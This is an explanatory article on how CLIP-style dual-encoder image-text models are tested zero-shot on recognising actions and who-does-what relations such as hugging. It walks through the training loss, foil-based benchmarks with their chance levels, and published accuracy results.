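# Does CLIP recognise relations such as people hugging? What zero-shot tests of image-text models show

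## What does CLIP do, and how can it be tested on relations?

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a model that scores how well a piece of text fits an image. OpenAI trained it on about 400 million captioned images, without a fixed set of categories, and released it in 2021 with the paper *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. CLIP can still sort photographs into categories by scoring how well each category name supplied by a user fits the picture. Researchers call this kind of test zero-shot because the model gets no further training for the task.

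The method works well for objects. ImageNet is a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, mostly animals and everyday things, so random guessing would be right once in a thousand tries. In *SigLIP 2*, Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) report that one mid-sized version of CLIP classified 68.3% of the images correctly, and their newer model of the same size classified 78.2% correctly.

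A photograph also shows relations, such as a cup standing on a table, a man chasing a dog, or two people hugging. The same people and things can be related in many different ways, so a list of what is in the picture is not enough to determine what is happening. Hugging is a convenient example because a still photograph can show it, and a sentence about it usually includes who is hugging whom.

### Two encoders and one loss

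A CLIP model consists of two neural networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector, which is a list of several hundred numbers, and the text encoder turns a caption into a vector with the same number of entries. The program scales both vectors to length one and takes their dot product by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the products. The result is the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which serves as the similarity score. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. CLIP is called a dual encoder because the two networks process the picture and the caption separately, and their outputs are combined only in this final comparison.

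Delisle and Perona (2026) write in *CompoSET* that dual encoders such as CLIP remain central to image search because a search service can compute the vectors of all its pictures once, store them, and compare each new query with them. A generative vision-language model, which reads an image and a question together and writes an answer, has to run again for every combination of picture and question. But a dual encoder processes the picture before any caption arrives. If the picture's vector does not record that the woman on the left is hugging the man on the right, no wording of the caption can recover it.

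OpenAI trained the two encoders together, on batches of 32,768 image-caption pairs. Within a batch the program scores every image with every caption. That makes more than a billion pairings, of which only 32,768 are genuine. Training adjusts both networks so that genuine pairings score higher and the rest score lower. The quantity that it tries to make small is the loss, and Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, write CLIP's loss in a form equivalent to this:

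$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_j}}+\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{t\,x_j\cdot y_i}}\right)$$

N is the number of pairs in the batch. The vectors x_i and y_i represent image i and its caption, both scaled to length one, so x_i · y_j is the similarity score of image i with caption j. The positive number t magnifies differences between scores. Training adjusts t along with the encoders, and OpenAI capped it at 100.

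In the left-hand fraction, the numerator comes from image i and its own caption, and the denominator sums the same expression over all N captions in the batch. The fraction is therefore between 0 and 1, and it is close to 1 when the image's own caption scores much higher than the others. The right-hand fraction does the same for caption i against all N images. The negative logarithm turns a fraction near 1 into a loss near 0. If every pairing had the same score, each fraction would be 1/N and the loss would be log N, about 10.4 for a batch of OpenAI's size. The loss is symmetric because it weights the image-to-caption and caption-to-image directions equally.

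The formula doesn't refer to objects, actions or roles. The encoders learn whatever helps to distinguish an image's real caption from the other captions in the batch, most of which belong to unrelated pictures.

SigLIP, a family of models that Zhai and colleagues introduced, judges each image-caption pair separately instead of making the pairs in a batch compete. A sigmoid function turns the pair's scaled-up score plus a learned offset into a probability that the image and caption belong together. This change reduces the memory needed for training and leaves the dual encoder unchanged.

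Later models with CLIP's two-encoder design mostly add training tasks to one of these two losses. SigLIP 2 keeps the sigmoid loss. Tschannen and colleagues add a third network that writes captions during training and, for the last fifth of training, tasks in which the image encoder must predict features of the whole picture from part of it, or features of patches hidden from it. They do not release the captioning network, so users still get a dual encoder. *TIPSv2* (2026) keeps CLIP's own image-text loss and adds two losses that involve only images. All of these models return one score for one image and one caption, so a test for CLIP works on them unchanged.

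### From captions to labels

Suppose someone has a photograph of two people hugging and wants to label it "hugging", "shaking hands" or "dancing". They first write a caption for each label. OpenAI's usual pattern was "A photo of a {label}.", but for actions something like "A photo of people hugging." reads more naturally. CLIP's text encoder turns each caption into a vector, and its image encoder does the same for the photograph. The program then computes the cosine between the photograph's vector and each caption's vector. The answer is the label whose caption has the highest cosine.

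With invented numbers, the photograph might score 0.31 with "hugging", 0.27 with "shaking hands" and 0.22 with "dancing", so the answer is "hugging". The factor t magnifies these small gaps. At t = 100, a lead of 0.04 becomes a ratio of e⁴, about 55 to 1, and the three labels get shares of 98.2%, 1.8% and about 0.01%. *BiCLIP* (2026) explains that SigLIP models usually label pictures in the same way, although their training loss is different. The choice of formula does not affect the winner, because the magnifying factor and the offset are the same for every caption and do not change the ranking of the cosines.

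A share of 98.2% compares "hugging" only with the other two labels on the list. It does not estimate the probability that people are hugging. The procedure cannot return "none of these", so a photograph of strangers waiting for a bus will also get one of the three labels, possibly with a large share.

How much a correct answer shows also depends on the other labels. If the alternatives to "people hugging" are "a bowl of soup" and "an empty beach", CLIP can choose correctly just by detecting people. If they are "people shaking hands" and "people dancing", it must use the action or something associated with it, such as a dance floor.

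### What "recognising people hugging" can mean

As the bus-stop and soup examples show, the claim that CLIP recognises people hugging is ambiguous. It may mean only that the score reflects the presence of people. It may mean action recognition, where the score separates hugging from other things the same people could be doing, such as shaking hands. Or it may mean role binding, which is telling who does the action and who receives it, so that "the boy hugs the girl" scores higher than "the girl hugs the boy" when the boy is doing the hugging.

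How much each of these demands becomes clear from an imaginary program that treats a caption as an unordered heap of words. It has a number for how strongly each word goes with the picture, and it adds the numbers up:

$$s(\text{caption},\text{image})=\sum_{w\,\in\,\text{caption}} m(w,\text{image})$$

Such a bag-of-words matcher can detect presence, because "people" scores high on a picture with people in it. It can also handle action recognition. "The boy hugs the girl" and "the boy kisses the girl" differ in one word, so the comparison depends on whether "hugs" or "kisses" fits the picture better, and a program can learn to associate "hugs" with bodies close together and arms around shoulders. It can't handle role binding, because "the boy hugs the girl" and "the girl hugs the boy" contain the same words and so get the same total score whatever the picture shows.

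The same failure occurs when a scene contains two actions. If a photograph shows two old men hugging while two young men shake hands, the matcher cannot distinguish the correct caption from one with "old" and "young" swapped. Every action word in both captions fits the picture.

So a model that names actions well may still be matching images to captions by which words and things occur, ignoring their arrangement. This is usually called bag-of-words behaviour, after *When and Why Vision-Language Models Behave like Bags-of-Words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022). CLIP's text encoder takes in words in order and generally gives different vectors to two arrangements of the same words, so CLIP is not literally a sum over words. Only a test can show whether the difference between those vectors corresponds to the difference between the two scenes.

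From early on, test designers have treated recognising an action and working out who does it to whom as separate abilities. *VALSE* (Parcalabescu, Cafagna and colleagues, 2021) has one set of 648 items in which the wrong caption changes the verb ("a man smiles at a woman" instead of "a man shouts at a woman"). In another set of 949 items, the wrong caption keeps the verb but swaps the participants, so the model must work out whether the man or the woman is shouting.

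Abtahi and Maksud (2026), in *ROLECUE*, take the separation further with images they generated. Each image shows a person in red and a person in blue in one of twelve actions, including hugging. For every action, the agent (the person acting) is red in half the images and blue in the other half, and stands on the left as often as on the right. A program that always favours red, or always favours the person on the left, is therefore right only half the time. The set has four separately generated images for each combination of action, agent colour and agent position, 192 in total. Both images in a role-reversed pair show the same action, so a model could name the action perfectly without being able to identify who is doing it.

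Hugging is an awkward test of roles, though, because when two people embrace each other, "Anna hugs Ben" and "Ben hugs Anna" are both true. A usable picture has to show a one-sided hug, such as one person with their arms around another whose arms hang at their sides. Abtahi and Maksud had human judges confirm the intended agent in all their images, but some models still did much worse on chasing than on the other actions. Abtahi and Maksud suggest this is probably because a single still frame doesn't make it clear enough who is chasing. Some apparent failures of role binding may therefore be due to photographs that don't show the roles clearly.

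### Foils and test formats

The oldest way to test a CLIP-type model is the list of labels described above. With K labels, random guessing is right one time in K. The entries can also be full sentences. Yuksekgonul and colleagues test whether a model picks the well-formed sentence from a list of five, made up of the original caption and four versions with the words reordered, so random guessing is right 20% of the time.

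Most tests of relations use one image with two captions, a true one and a foil, which is a wrong caption that differs from the true one in a single respect. The model passes an item if it scores the image higher with the true caption, so random scores pass half the items. Foils are usually called hard negatives when developers add them to training data, and many authors use that term for test foils too.

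The difference between the true caption and the foil (the false caption) determines what a test item can show. *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three kinds of foil.

A replacement changes a word or phrase in the caption, so "two people hugging" becomes "two people kissing". A swap exchanges two elements of the caption, so "the man chases the dog" becomes "the dog chases the man". An addition adds something to the caption that the picture does not show.

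A bag-of-words matcher can pass a replacement test, but by the argument about word sums it can at best tie on a swap test that keeps exactly the same words. Delisle and Perona call these two kinds of test "modify" and "swap", and point out that swapping removes mere presence as a cue.

Items that replace a relation are much more common than items that reverse who does what. Of the 7,512 items in *SugarCrepe*, 1,406 replace a relation, while 246 swap two objects and 666 swap two attributes such as colours. Hsieh and colleagues left out swaps of two relations because the results are mostly nonsense. Among the 1,776 image pairs of *CompoSET*, 101 change an action and only 45 reverse a role, since a reversal needs a scene with at least two agents. An overall score on collections like these therefore mostly measures something other than who does what to whom. Yuksekgonul and colleagues assembled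 a larger set of reversed relations, with 23,937 items that pair "X relation Y" with "Y relation X", such as "the horse is eating the grass" with "the grass is eating the horse". These items cover 48 relations, many of them spatial, such as "behind" or "to the right of", so the overall score doesn't directly measure recognition of actions between people either.

A foil must also be false of the image. In an example from Hsieh and colleagues, a caption describes a man and a child on a sofa, and changing "child" to "girl" may leave it true. For hugging, a careless procedure could offer "embracing" or "cuddling" as a different action, though either word could describe the same hug. Parcalabescu and colleagues accept an item only if the foil differs minimally from the caption and does not describe the image, and independent judges agree that the caption fits and the foil does not.

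Replacement is still a common way to build foils. *Where Does Composition Break?* (2026) replaces exactly one object, attribute or relation in each true caption, then checks that language models that never see the image cannot pick out the true caption from its wording.

The test can also run the other way, with one caption and two images. Hendricks and Nematzadeh (2021), in *Probing Image-Language Transformers for Verb Understanding*, collected pictures for 421 verbs. For example, they paired a sentence about a girl lying on grass with a matching picture and one of a girl sitting on grass. They judged each picture separately, counting it as a match if the model's output reached 0.5, because a model could rank the pictures correctly with outputs of 0.91 and 0.90 while still wrongly accepting the second. CLIP's training does not set such a threshold, since its loss only compares scores within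 a batch, so the natural test for CLIP is which picture scores higher. Chance is again one half.

Test designers have favoured the two-caption format mainly because writing a wrong caption is easier than finding a photograph that differs from another only in the action. In *BiVLC*, Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues (2024) see no theoretical reason to prefer choosing between captions over choosing between images. They used an image generator to make a picture for each wrong caption in *SugarCrepe*, and human annotators chose the best of four attempts or rejected them all. A second round of annotation removed pairs in which the new picture also fitted the original caption. The two rounds discarded 61% of the items, so checking offset part of the work saved by using a generator.

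*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduced a test format with two images and two captions, where each caption is true of one image and serves as the false caption for the other. Its paired captions use the same words in a different order. Each item yields four similarity scores, one for each pairing of image and caption.

### Three scores and their chance levels

Call the images I₁ and I₂ and their true captions C₁ and C₂, and write s(C, I) for the similarity score of a caption with an image. An item passes image-to-text if each image scores higher with its own caption than with the foil:

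$$s(C_1,I_1)>s(C_2,I_1)\quad\text{and}\quad s(C_2,I_2)>s(C_1,I_2)$$

It passes text-to-image if each caption scores higher with its own image than with the other one:

$$s(C_1,I_1)>s(C_1,I_2)\quad\text{and}\quad s(C_2,I_2)>s(C_2,I_1)$$

A model's image-to-text score is the share of items that pass the image-to-text condition, and its text-to-image score is the share that pass the text-to-image condition. The group score is the share that pass both, with no partial credit. The two conditions correspond to the two fractions in CLIP's training loss, one normalised over captions and the other over images, so CLIP was trained to match images and captions in both directions.

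Papers use conflicting names for these scores. Thrush and colleagues call the image-to-text score the "text score", because the model chooses a text, and the text-to-image score the "image score". *Why is Winoground Hard?* (2022) swaps these two names. The names "image-to-text" and "text-to-image" come from Miranda and colleagues, who adopted them to end the confusion.

Chance level is how often a model would succeed if its four scores were random numbers unrelated to the content. Image-to-text requires two comparisons, one for each image. Each is right half the time, and they share no scores, so they are independent and both are right with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The same reasoning gives 1/4 for text-to-image.

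Chance on the group score is 1/6, or about 16.7%, as Delisle and Perona derive. To pass both directions, each of the two matching scores must beat each of the two mismatched scores, so the matching scores must take the top two places. Four different numbers can be ranked in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders, all equally likely for a random scorer. The matching scores take the top two places in 2 × 2 = 4 of these orders, since there are two ways to order the matching scores and two ways to order the others, and 4/24 is 1/6. Multiplying the chances for the two directions would give 1/16, which is too low because both directions use the same four scores, so passing one makes passing the other more likely. A random scorer that has passed one direction passes the other two times in three.

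These levels also matter when comparing results between formats. A model that picks the right caption for 80% of single images would pass the image-to-text test on only about 64% of two-image items if its errors were independent, because it must get both images right. The drop would come entirely from the stricter rule.

An invented example shows how the scores can come apart. It pairs the hugging photograph from the labelling example with a photograph of a handshake:

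| | Caption "hugging" | Caption "shaking hands" |
|---|---|---|
| Hug image | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Handshake image | 0.29 | 0.28 |

The text-to-image test compares each caption's scores across the two images, which are in the same column. The "hugging" caption scores 0.31 with the hug image and 0.29 with the handshake image. The "shaking hands" caption scores 0.28 with the handshake image and 0.27 with the hug image. Both captions score higher with the correct image, so the item passes the text-to-image test.

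Image-to-text compares the scores within each row. The hug image scores 0.31 with its own caption and 0.27 with the handshake caption. The handshake image scores 0.29 with "hugging" and 0.28 with its own caption, so the item fails image-to-text and therefore the group score too. CLIP would have passed a test that used only the hug image and the two captions.

CLIP fails here because the "hugging" caption scores high with both images, averaging 0.30 against 0.275 for "shaking hands". This general advantage outweighs the information that the handshake image provides. The scores still contain some information about which caption fits which image, since the matching scores add up to 0.59 and the mismatched ones to 0.56.

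The same error also raises the training loss. If these two pairs were a whole batch, with t at 100, the loss would be about 0.44, which is better than the 0.69 for uniform scores. Roughly three quarters of that 0.44 would come from the one comparison that went wrong. In actual training, a photograph of a handshake seldom shares a batch with a nearly identical photograph of a hug, so training rarely pushes the model to correct such an error.

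An extreme version of the same bias explains why models can end up below chance. If a score were only the sum of a general bonus for the caption and a general bonus for the image, passing the image-to-text test would require the first caption's bonus to be both larger and smaller than the second's, which is impossible. Text-to-image would require the same of the images' bonuses, so the model would score exactly 0% on all three measures. The chance levels of 25% and 16.7% assume random scores with no such bias, and a result well below them suggests a systematic bias towards certain captions or images that outweighs the match between the two. In a test with one image and two captions, a bias towards certain captions could just as easily inflate the result, if the true captions happened to be the kind of sentence the model scores highly.

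## Can CLIP pick out hugging from a list of actions?

OpenAI's original paper tested CLIP on choosing an action from a list, using two collections of short video clips, and CLIP did well on both. Kinetics-700 covers 700 actions, and UCF101 covers 101, many of them sports. CLIP takes still pictures, so OpenAI gave it only the middle frame of each clip and captions made from the action names.

OpenAI compared CLIP with ResNet-50, a standard image network trained on ImageNet. It fitted a simple classifier on top of ResNet-50 using labelled clips of every action, but gave CLIP only the actions' names. CLIP still scored 14.5 points higher on Kinetics-700 and 7.7 points higher on UCF101.

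OpenAI's researchers conjectured that CLIP led ResNet-50 because captions often include verbs, whereas ImageNet's labels are nouns. The comparison could not isolate the effect of verbs, because CLIP had also trained on about 300 times as many pictures and used a larger network. But *Verbs in Action* (2023) attributes weak verb understanding partly to a strong bias in image-text data towards objects and other things visible in a single frame. Both claims can be true, since captions may contain more verbs than ImageNet's labels do and still be mostly about objects.

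### Results for newer models

Those results are from 2021. In *Perception Encoder*, Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared CLIP with SigLIP 2 and with their own CLIP-type model, also called Perception Encoder. Meta trained that model on 5.4 billion captioned images and then on 22 million captioned videos. For each clip, the researchers encoded eight frames separately and averaged the vectors. The table gives the percentage of clips for which the model ranked the correct label first. HMDB51 is another video collection, with 51 actions.

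| Model | Kinetics-400 | Kinetics-700 | UCF101 | HMDB51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, mid-sized | 58.4 | 46.1 | 68.9 | 43.2 |
| SigLIP 2, same size | 58.7 | 48.4 | 82.0 | 42.3 |
| Perception Encoder, same size | 65.6 | 55.8 | 84.6 | 48.2 |
| SigLIP 2, largest tested | 69.8 | 61.8 | 90.7 | 51.8 |
| Perception Encoder, largest | 76.9 | 69.1 | 90.7 | 61.1 |

Mid-sized SigLIP 2 beats mid-sized CLIP by about ten points on ImageNet's objects, but by only 0.3 points on Kinetics-400, and it is slightly behind on HMDB51. Better object recognition therefore did not carry over to these actions. Training on video helped more, raising the largest Perception Encoder's score from 64.3% to 69.1% on Kinetics-700 and from 55.5% to 61.1% on HMDB51.

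Every model does worse on HMDB51 than on Kinetics-400, even though HMDB51 has the shortest list of labels in the table. This is probably because many HMDB51 actions are body movements, such as sitting, turning or hugging, which involve fewer telltale objects than playing the guitar does.

*Clipstral* (2026), from Mistral AI, compares more than a dozen recent models using the same procedure and includes an easier test and a much harder one. On Stanford40, a set of photographs of 40 everyday actions, the largest Perception Encoder labelled 98.0% correctly and a large SigLIP 2 model 94.6%. Hugging is not one of the 40 actions, most of which involve an object such as a bicycle or a violin.

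The same two models scored only 10.9% and 8.7% on Something-Something v2, a harder test. Its labels describe events without naming the object, such as "moving something across a surface until it falls down", and the order of events matters. Averaging the frame vectors loses this order, because a clip played backwards has the same average. Mistral's own model, also called Clipstral, processes the frames jointly and scored 24.9%. The low scores are therefore weak evidence about hugging, which a single photograph can show.

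### Choosing among 504 verbs

*Seeing Beyond Classes* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to the question with a test on SWiG, a collection of photographs. Each photograph is labelled with one of 504 verbs for its main activity. SWiG has 25,200 test images, an average of 50 per verb. Random guessing would put the right verb first about 0.2% of the time and in the top five about 1% of the time.

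Given one caption per verb, in the form "a photo of [verb]", a large version of CLIP, ViT-L/14, ranked the right verb first for 38.7% of the images and in its top five for 64.7%. The smaller ViT-B/32 scored 30.2% and 55.5%. Some errors are less serious than they look, because the list contains overlapping verbs, such as "buying" and "shopping", and the test accepts only one answer per image.

Lei and colleagues then tried to improve the results without any further training, by giving CLIP more text about each verb. They asked GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI, which visible features would help to identify each action. For "shopping", the answers included pushing a cart or carrying a basket. CLIP's text encoder turned each description into a vector, and the program combined the descriptions with the verb's name:

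$$\text{score}(v)=(1-\lambda)\cos(x,t_v)+\lambda\sum_{d}w_d\cos(x,t_d)$$

Here x is the image vector, t_v is the vector of the caption naming the verb, and t_d is the vector of one description of that verb. The weights w_d add up to 1, and λ sets how much the descriptions count relative to the name.

The weights are meant to favour descriptions that set a verb apart from the others. Calculating them would normally require labelled photographs, so Lei and colleagues had the language model write descriptions of whole scenes for every verb and used the vectors of these texts in place of image vectors. For each description d, they measured its average cosine with the scenes of each verb and divided by the total over all verbs. The result is 504 shares that add up to 1. They then calculated the entropy of the shares, H_d, which is low when a few verbs have most of the total and high when the total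 is spread evenly. The weight is

$$w_d=\frac{e^{1/H_d}}{\sum_{d'}e^{1/H_{d'}}}$$

so a description that fits only a few verbs counts for more.

With ViT-L/14, the whole method raised the share of images with the right verb first from 38.7% to 42.0%, and the share with it in the top five from 64.7% to 68.4%. Nearly all of the gain comes from the descriptions. On ViT-B/32, they raised the first-place share from 30.18% to 32.13%, and the weights then raised it to 32.41%. The entropy of a description's shares across the 504 verbs is at most log 504, about 6.2, and stays close to that unless the description fits a few verbs far better than the rest, so the weights are probably almost equal.

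The image vectors stayed the same, so the improvement suggests that for some of the pictures CLIP got wrong with the verb alone, the vector already held enough information to pick the right verb, but CLIP could not use it with such a short caption. That information may not be about the action itself. One of the descriptions for "studying" mentions books or notes on display, which CLIP can match by recognising objects.

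Adding information about participants helped less. Lei and colleagues also tried a sentence pattern that lists the roles in an action, such as a buyer, the goods, a seller and a place, but on ViT-B/32 this raised the first-place score only from 30.18% to 30.59%. The pattern uses general role names and does not say who is in the picture, so the result does not show whether CLIP can tell the roles apart.

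### Is there a score for hugging itself?

Several of the standard action lists include hugging. *The Kinetics Human Action Video Dataset* (2017) lists 517 clips of hugging and 733 of kissing. HMDB51 has classes for hugging, kissing and shaking hands, but UCF101 has no hugging class. HICO-DET labels photographs with pairs of an action and an object, and the copy hosted on Hugging Face pairs "hug" with "cat". "Person" is also one of HICO-DET's objects, so people hugging people have a label too.

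Smaller video datasets for studying interactions between people also include hugging. According to *Analyzing Human-Human Interactions* (2018), a survey of the field, Hollywood2 has film clips of four kinds of interaction: fighting, shaking hands, hugging and kissing. ShakeFive2 includes hugs, handshakes, fist bumps, high fives and passing objects, and is difficult because these interactions are so similar.

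Nobody appears to have published CLIP's accuracy on any of these hugging classes, or a count of the actions it confuses with hugging. The overall scores don't show how well it recognises hugging, because one class has little effect on them. If the classes are about the same size, getting every hugging clip wrong would lower a model's score by only a quarter of a percentage point on Kinetics-400, which has 400 classes, and by about two points on HMDB51. Lei and colleagues also report a single average over all 504 verbs.

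In *Advancing Vision-based Human Action Recognition*, Shandilya, Kappan and colleagues (2025) charted, for each action in UCF101, how often CLIP gave its frames each of the 101 labels. Frames of rope climbing received several other labels, some with high confidence. When they blacked out half of the pixels at random, CLIP often labelled frames of someone applying eye make-up as shaving a beard. The study is small and examined in detail mainly actions that CLIP found difficult, so it is more useful as a model for the missing chart on hugging than as a guide to CLIP's typical accuracy. A similar chart for HMDB51 would show how many hugs CLIP labels as kisses.

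HICO-DET would be a less reliable test of this because some of its labels are doubtful. *CrossHOI Bench* (2026) reports a manual check of 200 HICO-DET test images. In 29 the image lacked enough evidence for the label, and in 12 the moment shown was ambiguous, a total of 20.5%. A photograph of two people with their arms half extended is similarly ambiguous, because they could be about to hug or just letting go.

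### Do CLIP's scores track how quickly people recognise an action?

Keeping only the top label discards most of the information in CLIP's similarity scores. CLIP can label two photographs "eating" even though one is a typical example and the other is a strange one. Durovic, Mur and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling typicality in human action perception with CLIP representations*, tested whether CLIP's vectors capture this difference by comparing them with people's reaction times.

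Participants looked at a photograph of biking, cooking, dressing, eating or golf for 300 milliseconds. A masking image then covered it for 200 milliseconds, and participants decided whether a word, such as "biking", matched the action. The researchers put the same photographs through a version of CLIP and measured how far each image vector was from a norm for each action. They used two norms, the average vector of all the images of an action and the vector of the action's name.

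Both measures predicted reaction times. When the word matched the image, people answered faster if the image was close to the norm for its action. When the word didn't match, they were slower to reject it if the image was close to the norm for the action the word named. The name's vector was the better predictor for matching words, and the average image vector was better for mismatched words.

Durovic and colleagues also compared two smaller models, a CLIP trained on 15 million images with captions and a SimCLR trained on the same images without them. Both predicted the pattern of reaction times, though less well than the full CLIP. Since SimCLR could do this without captions, some of the agreement with people must come from visual similarity rather than verbs.

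The study did not include hugging, and its five actions are easy to tell apart by the things around them. A bicycle is enough to identify one of them, and a golf club another. The study is therefore weak evidence about whether CLIP's vectors would separate a hug from a handshake between the same two people.

### When the scenery gives the answer away

A list test checks whether the model picks the right label, not what it based that choice on. Suppose half of the hugging pictures in a test come from airport arrivals halls and no other action on the list takes place there. A program that recognised only airports could label all of those pictures "hugging" without processing the people. A program could use wedding settings in the same way to choose "dancing" or "kissing".

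A picture's background can also lead a model to the wrong answer. CLIP labelled a picture of someone studying as "coloring", which Lei and colleagues attribute to the colourful background. They also mapped which parts of a picture CLIP's output depended on. The map highlighted a child's hair and arms when they gave CLIP the word "sneezing", but the relevant areas when they gave it a description of sneezing instead.

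Context can also help identify an action. In *Learning Human-Human Interactions in Images from Weak Textual Supervision*, Alper and Averbuch-Elor discuss a photograph that could be labelled "dancing" or "celebrating a wedding", where a cake in the background helps to decide what is happening. People use such clues too, but the clues can mislead when they suggest a different action from the one taking place. Soldiers in uniform are more likely than other people to be saluting, they note, but the label is right only if the picture contains a salute. A good test for hugging would use pictures of two people at an airport who are not hugging, and of two people hugging in a setting that doesn't suggest a hug.

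### What a fixed list leaves out

The choice of labels also limits these tests. In a comparison based partly on an earlier survey, Alper and Averbuch-Elor list 11 kinds of interaction between people for Kinetics and estimate that there are about 50 among the 504 verbs of imSitu, the collection on which SWiG is based. Their own test set, *Waldo and Wenda*, has 1,000 photographs, each with a short, manually written description of the interaction. The descriptions contain 238 verbs and 575 distinct interactions, including huddling, swearing someone in and cutting a ribbon together.

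The photographs were chosen for variety, because ordinary photo collections are full of people standing side by side and posing. The figure of 575 therefore does not show how often these interactions occur in everyday pictures, but it does show how much a short list leaves out. With only "hugging", "kissing" and "shaking hands" to choose from, CLIP would probably label a team in a huddle "hugging", and a test without huddles would not reveal the mistake.

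*Waldo and Wenda* tests models that write captions for pictures, not CLIP's ability to match images to captions. Some of these models do use CLIP's image encoder, however. In one, Alper and Averbuch-Elor connected the encoder to the language model GPT-2. They kept the encoder fixed and trained the language side on about 127,000 images with short descriptions of interactions. They did the same with CLIPCap, an existing captioning model that also uses CLIP's encoder.

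The score measured how close the predicted verb was in meaning to the correct one, so "embracing" would earn credit for "hugging". A version of CLIPCap trained on ordinary web captions scored 0.35 out of 1. After the additional training on interactions, it scored 0.46 for its top guess and 0.65 for the best of its five most likely descriptions. These are average similarities, so 0.46 does not mean that 46% of the verbs were right.

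The image encoder did not change, so the improvement must come from better use of information it already supplied. This agrees with the result for the written descriptions of verbs. But the test doesn't show whether that information concerned the people's bodies or their surroundings, because a caption about a wedding, like a label, can match a picture because of the setting. Separating the two requires pictures in which the people and the setting stay the same while the action changes, as in edited image pairs, or captions for the same picture that differ only in the verb.

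## Does CLIP notice when only the verb in a caption changes?

To find out whether CLIP uses the verb in a caption, a test must keep the people and the setting as constant as possible. Some tests pair one caption with different photographs, while others pair one photograph with captions that differ only in the verb.

### One sentence and two photographs

Hendricks and Nematzadeh kept the sentence the same and changed the picture. Their dataset, SVO-Probes (for subject, verb, object), has pictures for 421 verbs. Each item starts from three words, such as "girl, lie, grass". A subject item changes these to "puppy, lie, grass", a verb item to "girl, sit, grass" and an object item to "girl, lie, beach".

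Hendricks and Nematzadeh took the triplets from Conceptual Captions, a set of three million captioned web images, and searched Google for photographs of each one. Annotators rejected photographs that did not show all three parts of the triplet and wrote a sentence for each of the rest. They then checked that the sentence for one photograph did not also fit the other photograph being compared. About 48,000 image-sentence pairs remained.

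A model that matches only nouns can pass the subject and object items, but the nouns give it little help with the verb items. The control is imperfect because the photographs of the girl lying and the girl sitting come from separate searches, so they may also differ in lighting, clothes and camera distance. Any of these differences can shift a score independently of the verb.

Hendricks and Nematzadeh tested models similar to ViLBERT, not CLIP. These models process the image and the sentence together and output a probability that the two match. An output of at least 0.5 counted as a match. Their main model was right on 60.8% of verb items, 67.0% of subject items and 73.4% of object items, where 50% is chance. These figures give equal weight to matching and mismatched photographs. On verb items, the model accepted 94% of the matching photographs but also 72% of those that showed the wrong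 action.

Verbs were the hardest part of the sentence whether the triplets were common or rare in the training data, so rare words do not explain the weakness. The training captions seem to matter, though. When trained on COCO, a smaller dataset whose captions people wrote for each picture, the same model rejected 55.5% of the wrong-verb photographs instead of 27.8%, but it also accepted fewer matching ones. Hendricks and Nematzadeh suggest that training on web captions, which often fit their pictures only loosely, leads a model to accept loose matches.

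*Beyond Image-Text Matching* (2024) argues that the matching test understates what such models have learned. In its tests, similar models had to fill in a hidden verb, and the right one was among their first five guesses about 74% of the time. That is a generous measure, since the other words in a sentence such as "a girl is ___ on the grass" already rule out most verbs.

### CLIP on the same items

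In later tests on SVO-Probes, CLIP scores a sentence against two photographs and is correct if the matching one scores higher. In *Scalable Performance Analysis for Vision-Language Models*, Castro, Ignat and Mihalcea (2023) found that CLIP ViT-L/14 was correct on 81.5% of verb items, 86.9% of subject items and 88.8% of object items. The smaller ViT-B/32 scored 79.0%, 83.6% and 88.1% in *Measuring Progress in Fine-grained Vision-and-Language Understanding* (Bugliarello, Sartran and colleagues, 2023), which used the 30,578 pairs still available online in November 2022.

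CLIP is therefore worse on verbs than on nouns, but it picks the right action about four times in five. Ranking is an easier test than accepting or rejecting each picture, so this is not a 20-point improvement on the models from 2021. ALBEF, a model that combines image and text before scoring them, did better than CLIP under the ranking rule, choosing correctly on 86.4% of the verb items in the comparison by Bugliarello and colleagues.

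Average precision, another measure, is higher when a model scores matching pairs above mismatched ones across the whole collection. On verb items, *Verbs in Action* reports an average precision of 52.3% for CLIP and 53.1% for the best of the 2021 models. CLIP can thus rank two pictures for one sentence fairly well, but its scores for different sentences are hard to compare.

Castro and colleagues also found that the scores of matching and mismatched pairs overlapped heavily. Captions with more concrete words scored higher with the right photograph, but their scores with the wrong one rose even more. Longer captions tended to score higher, so a long wrong caption could outscore a short correct one.

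The overlap is weak evidence for their conclusion that CLIP behaves like a bag of words. If some sentences score high with every picture, the two sets of scores will overlap even when CLIP ranks each pair of photographs correctly. A bag-of-words matcher could also pass these items, because the two photographs show different actions.

### Keeping the photograph and changing the verb

In VALSE, Parcalabescu and colleagues kept the photograph and replaced the verb in the caption. The photographs came from SWiG, the collection with 504 verbs, and the language model BERT suggested which of the other verbs would fit the sentence. This makes it harder to pick out the false caption just by how odd it sounds. CLIP gave the true caption the higher score on 75.6% of the 648 items.

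A text-only baseline is a better reference point than chance, which is 50%. Parcalabescu and colleagues used GPT-2 to pick the more predictable caption without the picture, and it was right 66.8% of the time. CLIP scored about nine points higher than GPT-2 and about 26 points above chance.

VALSE's other action items keep the verb and exchange the participants. CLIP scored 68.6% on these 949 items, but this is weak evidence that it recognises who is doing what to whom, because GPT-2 scored 76.9% without the pictures. Many of the foils are absurd, such as "A ball throws a tennis player," so GPT-2 could often pick the right caption by choosing the more sensible sentence. CLIP's score could come partly from the same kind of knowledge. Bugliarello and colleagues found that two captioning models that combine CLIP's image encoder with GPT-2 scored 86.5% and 87.9% on the swapped items, and they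 credit GPT-2 for part of this success.

*VL-CheckList* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) also changes the caption, using photographs from four collections, including SWiG. One set of its items replaces the relation between two things. An item counts as spatial if the original relation is a preposition, as in "cat on table", and as an action otherwise, as in "cat catches fish". CLIP gave the true caption a higher score on 74.1% of the action items, the best result among seven models, but on only 49.1% of the spatial items, the worst result and no better than chance.

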